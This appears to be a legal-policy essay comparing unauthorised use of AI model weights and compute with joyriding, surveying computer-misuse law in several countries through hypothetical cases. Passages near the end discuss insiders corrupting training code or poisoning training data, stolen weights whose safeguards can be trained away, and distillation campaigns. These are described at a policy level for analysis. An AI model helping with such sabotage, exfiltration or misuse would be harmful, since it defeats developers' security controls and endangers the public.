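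The Commission recommended against creating a new offence, for three main reasons. First, it saw no reason to make it a crime to use a neighbour's home computer without asking when it isn't a crime to go into their workshop and use the lathe without asking. Second, employers could discipline their own staff. Third, an outsider would first have to get into the computer, which the Commission wanted to make an offence anyway. Even among those who commented on the proposals and wanted wider reform, most accepted this.

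The comparison with a lathe is a good argument for consistency, but the law was already inconsistent. Parliament had singled out cars because joyriding was a nuisance, and there was no similar problem with lathes. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether people borrow computers often enough, or with bad enough results, to justify treating them like cars.

The argument about discipline fitted the workplaces of the time. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Threats to Computer Systems* (1986), a research report for companies' computer managers, describes a programmer who used the office computer to handle bookings for his holiday cottage. A temporary typist at the BBC wrote to her friends on her word processor and was caught when she accidentally sent a letter to every terminal and printer. Some employers tolerated such use and others banned it. According to the report, the costs were unlikely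 to be high and organisations could usually deal with the problem themselves.

One of its cases did reach a court. The manager of a small data processing department ran a system for a firm of accountants on his employer's computer for 18 months, and the accountants sent their payments to his home. Prosecutors charged him with "theft of computer printout". The court fined him £1,200 and ordered him to compensate his former employer for the computer resources, worth about $2,000. The charge resembles charging someone who borrowed a car with stealing its petrol, because the paper was the only thing he had plainly taken, though it was the least important part of what he had done.

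An engineer who fills 64 AI chips with private jobs for a weekend could use more than £6,000 of computing, probably more than the manager used in 18 months, even allowing for inflation. That weakens the assumption that the sums will be small. It does little to weaken the argument about discipline, because an AI engineer also has a much better job to lose.

The Commission's own report weakened its third reason, that an access offence would deal with outsiders. The Commission had first meant to propose an offence covering all unauthorised access. But Scottish courts sentenced careless drivers for the quality of their driving, even when somebody had died, and the Commission feared that courts would likewise sentence people for the access alone. An industrial spy might then receive much the same sentence as a curious schoolboy. It therefore limited its main offence to people who get into a program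 or data in order to inspect, add to, alter or corrupt it, and who do so to gain an advantage or to damage someone's interests. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison.

An outsider who only ran calculations on someone else's machine might argue that they had not inspected or altered anything. A prosecutor could reply that submitting a job adds data, and might well win. Still, the Commission rejected an offence of unauthorised use partly because the access offence would be "sufficient", and then narrowed the access offence.

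### Scotland's "theft of use"

Unlike English law, Scots law had an offence that might have covered borrowed computer time. In *Strathern v Seaforth* (1926), the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's supreme criminal court, upheld a charge of secretly taking and using a car without permission, although nobody alleged theft. Lawyers sometimes call this offence *furtum usus*, or theft of use. The judges developed it from older common law, and nothing in the principle confined it to vehicles. Joyriding later became a statutory offence, which is probably why the Scottish Law Commission found no modern cases.

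The offence has two parts, a clandestine taking and a use. A shared computer stays where it is, so the Commission doubted that someone who ran a private job on one had committed the offence. It thought that someone who took a small portable computer home to use might have committed it. The outsiders in Case 2 would not commit this offence, for much the same reason that the couple in the parked car would not commit the English joyriding offence.

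Borrowed discs seemed a better fit for theft of use, because somebody does take them away. But one respondent to the Commission argued that a disc exists to receive and store data, so a person who only reads what is already on it may not be "using" it. The Commission saw some force in this. The argument seems weaker for a drive full of AI weights, because the weights are there to be run. If an employee secretly borrowed such a drive for the weekend, that would be a fairly good modern example of theft of use. In Case 3, though, the employee copies the weights over a network and takes no object away.

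Scottish judges had also begun to relax the rule that a thief must intend to deprive the owner permanently. In *Milne v Tudhope* (1981), a builder in a payment dispute removed parts of a cottage he had been working on and held them until the owner paid. The court treated this as theft. Judges in such cases spoke of "certain exceptional cases" and of takings aimed at a "nefarious purpose". The Commission could not say whether copying a disc was exceptional or nefarious.

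It called the law unsatisfactory but recommended no offence for borrowed discs. It reasoned that the uncertainty affected everything people might borrow, so resolving it for discs alone would be unwise. In 1966, English reformers had considered a general offence of temporary deprivation and decided against it.

### England, and the first motor cars

Emma Nicholson, a Conservative MP, introduced a bill against hacking in April 1989, but it ran out of time. That October the Law Commission for England and Wales published a report on the subject. According to the All Party Parliamentary Internet Group, the Commission recommended the three offences that Parliament created in 1990. None of them makes using computer time a crime in itself. The Commission aimed the basic offence mainly at remote hackers but thought it would also cover insiders.

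The English Law Commission's later report did not add the Scottish requirement of a purpose to the basic offence, so in England a curious intruder who wanted only access would be guilty. Lord Fraser of Carmyllie, a minister, told the House of Lords that the later report had drawn on much more evidence and that it would be sensible to have the same law throughout the United Kingdom (Hansard (1989)).

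Michael Colvin, another Conservative MP, sponsored the bill that became the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In the Commons debate of 9 February 1990, he compared computers with the first motor cars (Hansard, 1990). He said Parliament had needed special laws for cars even though it already had laws about horse-drawn carriages, and that it now needed special laws for computers. He guessed that there were about as many computers in offices, factories and homes as there were cars outside.

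Colvin was arguing that a new machine needed its own law, not that using a computer without permission was like joyriding. His colleague William Powell preferred to compare hacking to burglary, saying that it might be innocent fun for some people, "but it is burglary". The choice of comparison affects how much the length of an intrusion matters. Joyriding seems less serious than theft because the owner gets the car back, but few people would consider a burglary less serious because the burglar left after ten minutes.

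Colvin also explained why a short intrusion can be expensive. If he hacked into a hospital's computer and changed nothing, the hospital would still have to check its records, because it couldn't know that. He said the bill aimed to protect the trustworthiness of computers, not the information in them. The argument fits Case 2 rather well, because a developer that finds strangers using a restricted model has to work out what they did with it, even if they say they were only curious.

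Colvin's evidence of a problem was weaker. Industry put the cost of computer misuse at between £400 million and £2 billion a year, but he admitted there were no reliable statistics. The Department of Trade and Industry had verified 270 cases over five years. Only six had come to court, and three had ended in successful prosecutions for fraud. Parliament passed the bill that summer, without waiting for the kind of visible, everyday nuisance that had led to the joyriding offence.

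Colvin said the bill put the onus on employers to leave staff "in absolutely no doubt" about what they were entitled to do. The engineer in Case 1 is still in roughly this position under English law.

### What New Zealand meant by "use"

The New Zealand Law Commission's *Computer Misuse* (1999) recommended four offences, for anyone who, without authorisation, intercepts, accesses, uses or damages data stored in a computer. The proposed offence of unauthorised use concerned the use of data, not machine time.

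"Use" in this scheme covered a person who gets into a computer and then does something unauthorised with the data found there. It also covered a person who had no part in the intrusion but receives and uses the data, knowing how the other person obtained it. The Commission compared the recipient to someone who receives stolen goods.

An offence in these terms would cover two situations that English law handles badly. The employee in Case 3 would be guilty of using the weights on Saturday as well as copying them on Friday. A friend who received the copy, knowing where it came from, would be guilty of running it. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the weights were property, because the New Zealand Law Commission refused to draw fine distinctions between information that is property and information that isn't.

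The proposal was severe, however. The Commission did not want to trivialise the criminal law by punishing every intrusion, so a person would commit the access offence only if they intended to cause harm or gain a benefit. But it thought carelessness should generally be enough for the use offence. It also suggested a maximum of ten years in prison for all four offences, leaving judges to distinguish serious cases from trivial ones. A journalist who read leaked files would have had reason to fear prosecution, and the report does not adequately address that problem.

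When New Zealand's Parliament legislated in 2003, it did not adopt a general offence of using data, but it did settle whether permitted users commit an offence by using a system for another purpose, a question that troubles English lawyers. Section 252 of the Crimes Act 1961 makes unauthorised access an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, but exempts anyone who is authorised to access a system and does so for a different purpose. Such a person can still commit a more serious offence under section 249 by dishonestly obtaining a benefit or service through the computer. An authorised engineer who ran a harmless private job would therefore not be guilty under section 252, but one who dishonestly took a large amount of computing might be guilty under section 249.

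### A student and a diet business

American courts dealt with the problem earlier, under the law of theft. Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, needed the university's computer for his dissertation. His adviser had neglected to arrange an account for him, so he charged his work to other departments' accounts. By one estimate, he used more than $26,000 worth of computer time. A court convicted him of grand larceny and gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

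In *Lund v Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the larceny conviction because larceny applied only to "goods and chattels" that a thief took and carried away, and computer time cannot be carried away. Prosecutors had again relied on printouts too. These were physical objects, but the evidence was that they were worth no more than scrap paper.

Members of the faculty testified that Lund would probably have got the computer time if he had asked. English law would excuse a joyrider who honestly believed that the owner would have consented. The Virginia court reversed Lund's conviction on other grounds, but the testimony helps to explain why the case has always looked more like bad administration than serious crime.

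Michael McGraw, an employee of the city of Indianapolis, used the city's computer to keep records for his private business selling a diet product. The city dismissed him, partly for selling the product at work. He then asked a former colleague to print out his business records and erase them, and the printout reached a supervisor. A jury convicted him of theft.

Indiana's theft law was wider than Virginia's, and in *State v McGraw* (1985) the state's Supreme Court was willing to assume that the use of a computer could be property. But theft also required an intention to deprive the owner of the property's value or use. McGraw's employer, a city, leased its computer service for a fixed charge, and the machine had never neared capacity. The records McGraw kept on it cost the city nothing and didn't interfere with anyone else's use. The majority compared him to someone who keeps personal belongings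 on an employer's empty bookshelf. One judge dissented, arguing that time and use make up much of a computer's value.

*McGraw* is the more useful decision for AI because its outcome depends on facts that can change. Few AI companies have chips to spare, and a private job on a busy cluster takes computer time from whoever is next in the queue. Under the majority's reasoning, a court could find that an engineer who ran such a job committed theft, but acquit one who ran the same job on idle chips. The dissent would treat both engineers alike.

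The majority also pointed out that Indiana had a lesser crime, criminal conversion, which punished unauthorised control over another person's property even without an intention to deprive the owner of it. McGraw's conduct, if criminal at all, was closer to conversion. Indiana therefore had roughly the kind of general offence that English reformers had rejected in 1966, and it covered computers as well as other property.

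### The states rewrite their laws

Virginia's legislature responded to *Lund* within about a year in the most direct way available, by declaring that computer time and services were property that could be stolen. This made borrowing a computer a form of larceny. The state later replaced the provision with a separate offence but named it "theft of computer services", so a student in Lund's position would still be called a thief.

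In *People v Weg* (1982), New York prosecutors accused a programmer at the city's Board of Education of using its computer to trace the pedigrees of racehorses. The state had an offence of theft of services, but it covered only business, commercial or industrial equipment, and the judge held that a school board's computer was none of these. Four years later the legislature created an offence called unauthorised use of a computer, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of about a year in jail. The basic offence of borrowing a car without permission, called unauthorised use of a vehicle, is a misdemeanour of the same class.

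California punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission uses or causes to be used computer services", and defines those services to include computer time. A first offence that causes no injury and involves no more than $950 of services carries up to a year in jail, and more serious cases can carry up to three years.

California also exempts some employees. The offence does not apply to an employee acting outside their job if they cause no injury, or if the services and supplies they use are worth no more than $250 in total. Injury includes denying other people access to the computer, so the exemption produces a result similar to that in *McGraw*. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who used idle chips, whatever their rental value. The legislature was probably thinking of personal uses involving things like holiday bookings and racehorses, rather than a weekend's use of an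 AI cluster.

### The federal exception for computer use

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains an exception for borrowed computer time. One of its offences covers accessing a computer without authorisation, with intent to defraud, and obtaining something of value. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years. The offence does not apply if the person obtained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year.

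When Congress wrote the offence in 1986, the exception for computer time had no financial limit. Every intruder uses a little of the machine's time, so counting that time as a thing of value would have turned simple trespass into fraud. Congress added the $5,000 limit ten years later. A Senate committee explained that hackers had broken into Cray supercomputers, among the fastest machines of the day, to run password-cracking programs, and had sometimes used far more than $5,000 of computer time.

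The limit is easy to apply in most cases. At £2 an hour for each chip, a weekend on 64 chips would exceed it, while a single chip would have to run for more than two months. A person who typed questions into a hosted model for a fortnight would probably fall below it, at least if a court counted only the processing time. The limit is harder to apply to restricted models, because the intruder wanted abilities that the developer wasn't selling to the public at any price. The exception also applies only to the fraud charge. An intruder who obtains information, which would probably include a model's answers, may be guilty of a lesser offence under another part of the Act.

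### The valet's joyride

The federal Act also punishes people who "exceed authorised access", and for years American courts disagreed over whether this included people who were allowed to use a computer but did so for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a car's registration details in a police database for money. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work, so his position was almost the same as that of the English constables in *Bignell*.

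In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Someone who may enter a database for one purpose does not commit the offence by entering it for another. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who send private emails or read the news on a work computer.

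In his dissent, Justice Thomas wrote that a valet may take a person's car to park it but may not take it for a joyride. He thought ordinary property law supported him, since permission to handle a thing for one purpose has never been permission to use it for every other purpose. English courts had reasoned similarly about drivers who used their employers' lorries in the evening.

The valet example is persuasive but weaker than it seems, because a car owner quickly notices that the valet has gone, and everyone understands what parking involves. An employer's computer rules may run to many pages that nobody reads, and the employer can change them at any time. The majority's rule leaves more people unpunished, but it is easier to obey.

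After *Van Buren*, an American engineer who ran a private job on a cluster they were allowed to use would probably not commit the federal access offence, but one who opened another team's restricted weights probably would. The court did not decide whether a limit on access must be built into the computer's settings or can be a written policy. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that checking sports scores or paying bills at work was not enough for a federal charge. The decision does not help the outsiders in Cases 2 and 4, because they never had permission.

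### Taking a computer service

Singapore and Canada both punish people for using a computer without permission. Their statutes call this use a "computer service", which Singapore's Act defines to include "computer time, data processing and the storage or retrieval of data". The New Zealand Law Commission set out both laws for comparison.

| | What the person does | Mental element | Maximum prison sentence |
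|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Uses or accesses a computer or computer service without authorisation | Knowledge that there is no permission | About one year |
| California | Uses computer services without permission | Knowledge | One year for a minor first offence; three years for serious cases |
| Singapore | Gains access without authority in order to obtain a computer service | Knowledge | Three years for a first offence |
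| Canada | Obtains a computer service, directly or indirectly | Acting "fraudulently and without colour of right" | Ten years |

Canada's offence followed a case much like Lund's. Students at the University of Alberta had used the university's computer without permission, and prosecutors charged one of them, Michael McLaughlin, with fraudulently using a telecommunication facility. In 1980 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the computer was not a telecommunication facility. Parliament created the computer service offence five years later. Canadian law already counted temporary deprivation as theft, but Parliament still found it needed a more specific offence for computers, as it had for cars.

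The Canadian wording suits Case 1 better than the Singaporean wording. A person in Canada can be guilty without unauthorised access if they obtained the service fraudulently and did not honestly believe they were entitled to it. Singapore's Act requires unauthorised access and borrows much of its language from the English Act, so an engineer with a valid login could raise the same defence there as in England.

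The closest thing to a conviction for joyriding on a computer network may be a case from Singapore. In 2006, 17-year-old Garyl Tan Jia Luo used a neighbour's wireless internet connection without permission. He pleaded guilty to the computer service offence, and in January 2007 a court sentenced him to 18 months' probation. He hadn't stolen a file or damaged a machine, and the neighbour kept the connection throughout. Many people would find a criminal record excessive for this, and it is the sort of prosecution Lord Stonham predicted in 1968 with his example of a borrowed lawnmower. A single case is little evidence of how often prosecutors use the offence.

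Some countries have made unauthorised computer use a separate offence but given it the same maximum sentence as theft. Canada's maximum is ten years, the same as for stealing property worth more than $5,000, and Singapore's is three years, the same as for simple theft. These countries have a separate offence because computer time doesn't fit the definition of property. The English joyriding offence is defined differently from theft and also has a much lower maximum. Of the four laws in the table, New York's is the closest to it.

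### From computer time to AI models

Microsoft has already invoked the federal Act over hosted AI models, in its civil case against Storm-2139. It is less clear whether any prosecutor has charged someone under the computer service offences for running an AI model.

These laws could probably cover unauthorised use of AI models or compute without any change to their wording. A hosted model takes in a question, processes it and returns an answer, which is data processing on any ordinary understanding. A court wouldn't have to decide who owned the weights or whether they were property. Cases 2 and 4 would be covered, and so would Case 1 in Canada if the engineer had acted fraudulently.

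These offences would cover Case 3 only briefly, if at all. The employee may use the company's computers for a moment to copy the weights, but then runs them on a server they pay for themselves, so the company provides no service on Saturday or Sunday. Legislators wrote these offences when the valuable thing was time on somebody else's machine. Of the reform proposals from those years, only New Zealand's offence of using data would cover an employee who copies the model and runs it elsewhere.

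## Can weights or compute be given back?

A large part of the case for treating joyriders more leniently than thieves is that they eventually give up the car and the owner usually gets it back. Mostly, nothing similar happens when someone stops using AI weights or compute. The developer still has the weights that were copied, so there is nothing to return, and processing time can't be given back once it has been used.

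| | Borrowed car | Copied weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner lose the use of it meanwhile? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if anyone else wanted the machines |
| What would giving it back mean? | The owner has the car again | The taker deletes every copy | Nothing; the taker can only stop, and perhaps pay |
| Can the owner check? | Yes, by looking at the drive | Only for copies that somebody can find | Mostly, from the cluster's own records |
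| What might the taker keep? | Little except the memory of the trip | A hidden copy, and whatever the model produced | The results of the job |

An outsider who runs a hosted model, as in Case 2, has no copy of the weights to delete but can keep all of its output, as the employee in Case 3 can.

### Deleting one copy

If the employee in Case 3 sent the weights back on Monday morning, the company would gain nothing, because it already has them. The only useful thing the employee can do is delete the copy.

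A car can be in only one place, so once a joyrider returns it, the owner knows that nobody else has it. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so even if the employee shows an investigator an empty folder on the rented server, other copies may still exist elsewhere.

Another copy might exist even if the employee is telling the truth. The firm that rents out the server may make automatic backups. Deleting a file also often removes only the computer's record of where it is stored, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An employee who is lying might have a second copy on a drive at home. Investigators can search only the machines they know about, so they could miss a copy stored elsewhere.

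Transfer records can reduce the doubt considerably. Suppose the model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or about a terabyte in total. Moving a full copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. If the server firm's records show a terabyte arriving on Friday night and only a few megabytes leaving before Sunday, the employee probably didn't send a full copy anywhere else from that server. This is good evidence, but it depends on the records being complete and on the employee having used only one server.

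Prosecutors had a similar problem with early joyriders, who could say that they had always meant to leave the car where its owner would find it. Parliament solved it with an offence that didn't depend on whether the driver meant to keep the car. The problem would return if a law punished keeping a copy of weights more heavily than borrowing one. Any defendant who had deleted one copy could claim to have only borrowed the weights, and the prosecution would have to prove otherwise.

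Prosecutors would also have less evidence of whether someone meant to keep the weights than they do with cars. False number plates suggest that a driver meant to keep the car, and a car abandoned near the driver's home suggests the opposite. A deleted file looks the same whether the employee had finished with the model or kept another copy.

Even an honest employee can't prove to the company that no copy survives, so the company would be sensible to plan as if one does. It can't cancel a set of weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies' safety teams, distinguishes copying from misuse inside a company for this reason. Once a copy has left, the developer no longer controls the model, and whoever has it can train away its safety measures and use it on a large scale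 with nobody watching.

Parliament's solution for cars would still work for the basic offence. If the crime is complete when the employee makes the copy, nobody has to prove what happened to it afterwards. The basic computer misuse offence already works this way. A lighter offence for people who give the weights up is much harder to justify, because nobody can check whether they have kept a copy. A judge could still give some credit to an employee who promptly deleted the copy and handed over their devices, since that makes a surviving copy less likely.

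### A weekend on 512 chips

Compute time cannot be given back once it has been used. But unlike with weights, the owner can usually find out what happened, because a cluster's scheduling software normally records who ran which job, on how many chips and for how long.

Suppose an employee takes over 512 chips for a 48-hour weekend, or 24,576 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An index of actual transactions was $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. The weekend's use was worth $67,338 at the transaction price and $86,753 at the advertised price. A court should probably use the transaction price, because an advertised price is only what a seller hopes to get. A leading developer's newest chips would cost more than the H100,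 which dates from 2022.

These figures show what the employee would have paid to rent the chips. What the employer lost could be much smaller or much larger.

If the cluster would otherwise have stayed idle, the employer lost little except electricity. At one kilowatt per chip and 25p per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost at most about £6,100, and rather less after subtracting the power that idle chips draw anyway. The judges who compared Michael McGraw's use of the city computer to keeping belongings on an empty bookshelf would probably have agreed.

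But using an idle chip can still deprive its owner of income if the owner could have rented it out. Some companies do rent out their spare capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Whether this employer would have found a tenant for one particular weekend depends on the market. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a surge in demand for GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip, and a 40% rise in H100 rents. By November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden glut. The same private job might therefore have cost the employer rental income in April but only electricity in November.

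Suppose the company had scheduled a training run on the 512 chips for Friday evening, and the employee's job delayed it until Sunday. If the company can rent other chips at once, it loses roughly the $67,338. Otherwise, the whole project may be two days late, with engineers and perhaps a customer waiting.

The loss could also spread to machines the employee never touched. A large training run splits its work across many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Suppose the run needed 4,096 chips and couldn't start without the missing 512. The other 3,584 would then be waiting too, and the company would have lost up to 196,608 chip-hours, worth about $539,000 at the transaction price. It could reduce the loss by giving the waiting chips other work or by starting a smaller run. Still, the loss might be eight times the value of what the employee used, and the employee might not have known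 about the run.

A court could instead ask what the company would have earned by using the chips to sell AI output, but this gives a different figure again. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose during the year while the price of AI output plunged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were undercutting each other. An hour on a chip could therefore be expensive to replace even though the owner would have earned very little from it.

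An employee who pays the $67,338 comes fairly close to giving the compute hours back, provided the employer can buy others and wasn't in a hurry. But money can't restore a model's secrecy once the developer has lost control of it.

### Flaws and dangerous information

A person who stops using a model may keep output that is more useful than the access itself. For example, someone who asked a model like Mythos to look for weaknesses in a popular program could have a list of them within a weekend.

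Closing the account doesn't affect the list of flaws. The list does become less useful over time, because a flaw is worth much less once the maker has fixed it and people have installed the fix. That might take days for a web browser and years for the controls in an old factory.

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence from 2025 that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses and concerns AI tools in general, rather than models used without permission. It makes it plausible that an unauthorised user would be an attacker, but doesn't show how often this would be the case.

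Dangerous information lasts longer, because nobody can delete what a person has read. Moss, the Liverpool student, gave the exam paper back but still knew the questions. The most serious worry is about biological weapons. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help, and a novice with good instructions would still need materials and a laboratory.

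Those safeguards may be missing from the versions that employees can access. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual safety filters, to test what it can do. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much it helped people with virology protocols. An employee who took a copy of such a version for a weekend could do more harm than an outsider who had the ordinary version for two weeks.

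The timing of unauthorised use also matters. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Anyone who used it in early March would have had abilities that almost nobody outside the company had begun to prepare for.

### A rival model trained on the answers

Distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's outputs, is the best-documented way that using a model can have a lasting commercial effect. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. It says that DeepSeek used outputs from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3,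 and that Moonshot AI used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

The agencies concluded that distillation had made these companies' models much quicker and cheaper to develop. DeepSeek had quoted a training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies called misleading because it left out the true cost of the data. If the agencies are right, a company keeps the benefit even after it loses access and deletes the answers it collected, because its new model has already learned from them.

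Distillation on this scale differs from joyriding because the companies ran their campaigns for months or years and often paid for access, for instance by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The advisory is therefore better evidence of how outputs can be used than of how brief intruders usually use them.

However, a short intrusion could produce a lot of output. Suppose the employee in Case 3 ran the copied weights on 512 rented chips, each producing an average of 100 tokens a second. In 48 hours they would generate about 8.8 billion tokens, which is in the range the agencies describe, and they wouldn't need to keep the weights past Sunday. They would need a lot of money to rent the chips, and they would have to know what to ask, since billions of tokens of casual conversation wouldn't be much use for training a rival model.

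An outsider asking questions through a contractor's login would find this harder, because the developer can see the traffic and limit it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful for training. The developer can't get answers back after sending them, but it may be able to reduce their value in this way first. It can't alter the answers if someone is running a copy of the model on their own server.

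### Changes left in a model

A borrowed car might come back with a damaged brake that nobody notices until later. Doing similar damage to an AI system requires access to change the system as well as use it. A person typing questions into a hosted model doesn't normally have that access, but an employee might. Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could corrupt the code that trains a model, or put misleading material into the next model's training data. They warn that such changes could build up over time and be hard to detect.

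Finished weights are fairly easy to check for tampering. The developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with one made earlier. If even a single weight has changed, the fingerprints won't match. This doesn't work for a model that is still in training, because training constantly changes the weights. The developer would have to look for any sabotage in the data and code instead, and may not know what to look for.

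Delaney and colleagues were analysing risks, not reporting known incidents. Outsiders know very little about how companies use their unreleased models, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence either way. Someone who deliberately sabotages a model is not much like a joyrider, however brief their access. An employee who meant only to run an experiment but altered a shared file by mistake is a harder case.

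### Curiosity and small private jobs

Most of these consequences occur only if someone seeks them out. A person who gets into a restricted model and asks it for a poem gains only the poem. A student who trains a hobby model overnight on one idle chip uses about $33 of computing at the October price, but the employer may lose only the electricity. On the public evidence, the Discord group that reached Mythos may be a similar case, since its members reportedly avoided cybersecurity work.

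Unauthorised users are therefore likely to behave in very different ways, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as possible weapons-makers. Joyriders vary too. Many abandon the car undamaged, but a few injure someone, and the injury remains after the car is returned. A crash is hard to miss, though, and investigators can usually connect it to the car and its driver. If a curious stranger uses a model to find a software flaw and somebody exploits it a year later, the victim may never trace the attack back to the unauthorised use.

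Whether the developer can tell a harmless user from a dangerous one depends a good deal on where the model ran. If it ran on the developer's own servers, there may be a record of each question and answer. Someone would have to read them, as Colvin's hospital would have to check its records, but the developer could then be reasonably confident that the stranger had only wanted a poem. If the employee ran a copy on a private server, the employee controlled any record and may have deleted it along with the weights.

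An outsider who ran a hosted model for two weeks may be easier to clear than an employee who had a copy of the weights for one night. This is perhaps the best practical reason for treating the two differently, and it does not depend on how long each of them had access.

### What remains of the comparison with joyriding

The comparison with joyriding is closest in the offender's attitude. The employee in Case 3, like the serviceman who missed his bus, uses something valuable without permission but doesn't intend the owner to lose it. Prosecutors would also have the same difficulty proving intent as in joyriding cases, and would need a way to separate silly cases from serious ones.

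Used compute cannot be given back, so it is more like the petrol a joyrider burns than the car. Petrol is only a small part of what a joyrider's victim loses, whereas the compute an employee uses on a private job can be nearly the whole loss. The usual reason for leniency, that the owner got the property back, therefore does not apply, although a small job on idle chips may deserve leniency because it costs the owner so little.

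For weights, Delaney and colleagues' point about control explains the harm better than deprivation does. Deleting the copy may restore the developer's control over who has the model, but the developer can't be sure.

Aggravated vehicle-taking covers only damage that happens before the owner recovers the car, so the joyrider isn't responsible under that offence for what somebody does with it a month later. Copied weights have no moment of recovery, so they also lack this convenient cut-off. If a stranger took a second copy from the rented server on Saturday and used it in November, deleting the employee's copy on Sunday wouldn't obviously end the employee's responsibility for that use.

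Time is a poor measure of seriousness for both weights and compute. Using 512 chips for an hour consumes about as much computing as using one chip for three weeks, so a court would have to count chip-hours instead of days. With weights, the most important step may be over in the two hours it takes to copy them. Keeping the copy longer gives other people more chances to find it, but a judge could infer very little about the harm risked just from the fact that an employee had the weights for 48 hours.

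## Whose permission counts when weights sit in another company's cloud?

A car usually has one keeper and is in one place, so it is usually clear whose consent a joyrider lacked. A large AI model may belong to one company, run on a second company's machines and answer questions from a third company's staff. English computer misuse law can deal with an outsider who has permission from none of them, but it is harder to apply when one company has given permission that another would have refused.

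### One model, several companies

In a hypothetical but fairly typical arrangement, a developer in California trains a model and lets a cloud company run it on servers in Virginia, Dublin and London, with a copy of the weights in each place. A London bank pays for access through its account with the cloud company. The bank gives a login to a contractor who works from Leeds.

When she types a question, the cloud company's software sends it to whichever data centre has room. A large model may not fit on one machine, so a single copy can be spread across several. She doesn't know which country her answer came from, and the bank probably doesn't either.

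| Who | What they can normally permit | How they can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which companies host the model, who may use it and for what | End the contract, or block users if it controls the logins |
| Cloud company | Who may use its machines and accounts | Suspend the account or stop the machines |
| Bank | Which of its staff and contractors may use its account | Cancel the login |
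| Contractor | Nothing; she may only use the login herself | Not applicable |

Section 17 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets different tests of permission for the access and impairment offences. Under the access offence, permission must come from someone who can control access to the program or data. Under the impairment offence, it must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to allow the act. With a car, the same person would normally meet both tests. With weights in another company's cloud, the developer probably controls access to the weights, while the cloud company is responsible for the chips.

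Access is authorised if the user has consent from "any person" entitled to give it. If the bank and the developer are both entitled to decide who uses the model through the bank's account, the bank's consent is therefore enough, even if the developer would have objected. The prosecutor would have to show that the bank never agreed or had no right to agree. The bank's contract may settle that, but the contractor has probably never seen it. Being reckless about whether she had permission would not make her guilty, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*.

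Getting a password from the company that runs the computers doesn't necessarily amount to permission. Gareth Crosskey persuaded Facebook's staff to give him the password to the account of an actress's stepfather. He pleaded guilty to unauthorised access and impairment, and the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from twelve months to eight. His plea meant the courts did not have to decide whether Facebook's staff could consent on the account holder's behalf. But the appeal judges treated the harm to the actress and her stepfather as a serious aggravating factor, even though the computers were Facebook's.

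### A contractor shares her login

Suppose the contractor lends her login to a friend who wants to try a restricted model but whom the developer has never approved. Outsiders reached Mythos in much this way. Under *Allison*, the contractor's consent does not authorise the friend's access, so he is probably guilty of unauthorised access if he knew that she had no right to let him in.

The result may change if her work is late and her manager tells a colleague to use the login. The developer's contract might allow only named people to use the model, but the colleague is following his boss's instructions and has no reason to suspect a problem, so he almost certainly lacks the knowledge that the offence requires. The developer may be just as upset, especially if it restricted the model for safety reasons, but its remedy would be a claim for breach of contract.

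In the friend's case, the developer is the main victim, because it has lost control over who uses the model. The bank is also a victim if it pays for each question. The cloud company has lost very little, since somebody is paying for its chips.

The developer can prove whom it approved, but it can't prove that nobody at the bank or the contractor's firm gave the friend permission. The prosecutor would need a witness from each, and a firm that has just let a restricted model leak may be reluctant to provide one. Technical records can help: if the login also requires a code from the contractor's phone, the friend is unlikely to have used it without her help, unless he had the phone.

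To charge the contractor for helping her friend, a prosecutor in England would rely on the general law about assisting or encouraging crime. The Scottish version of the Act also covers enabling someone else to get unauthorised access, so it applies to her conduct more directly.

### A cloud employee runs a customer's weights

Another of the cloud company's customers is a small developer that keeps its own weights on rented servers. One evening, a cloud company engineer who repairs those servers starts the developer's model and uses it for a private project.

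His job permits him to do a great deal, such as restarting the machines and moving files from a failing disk to a healthy one. But, as with the employee in Case 3, permission for one kind of access doesn't cover another, so a court could find that he was allowed to move the weights but not to run the model.

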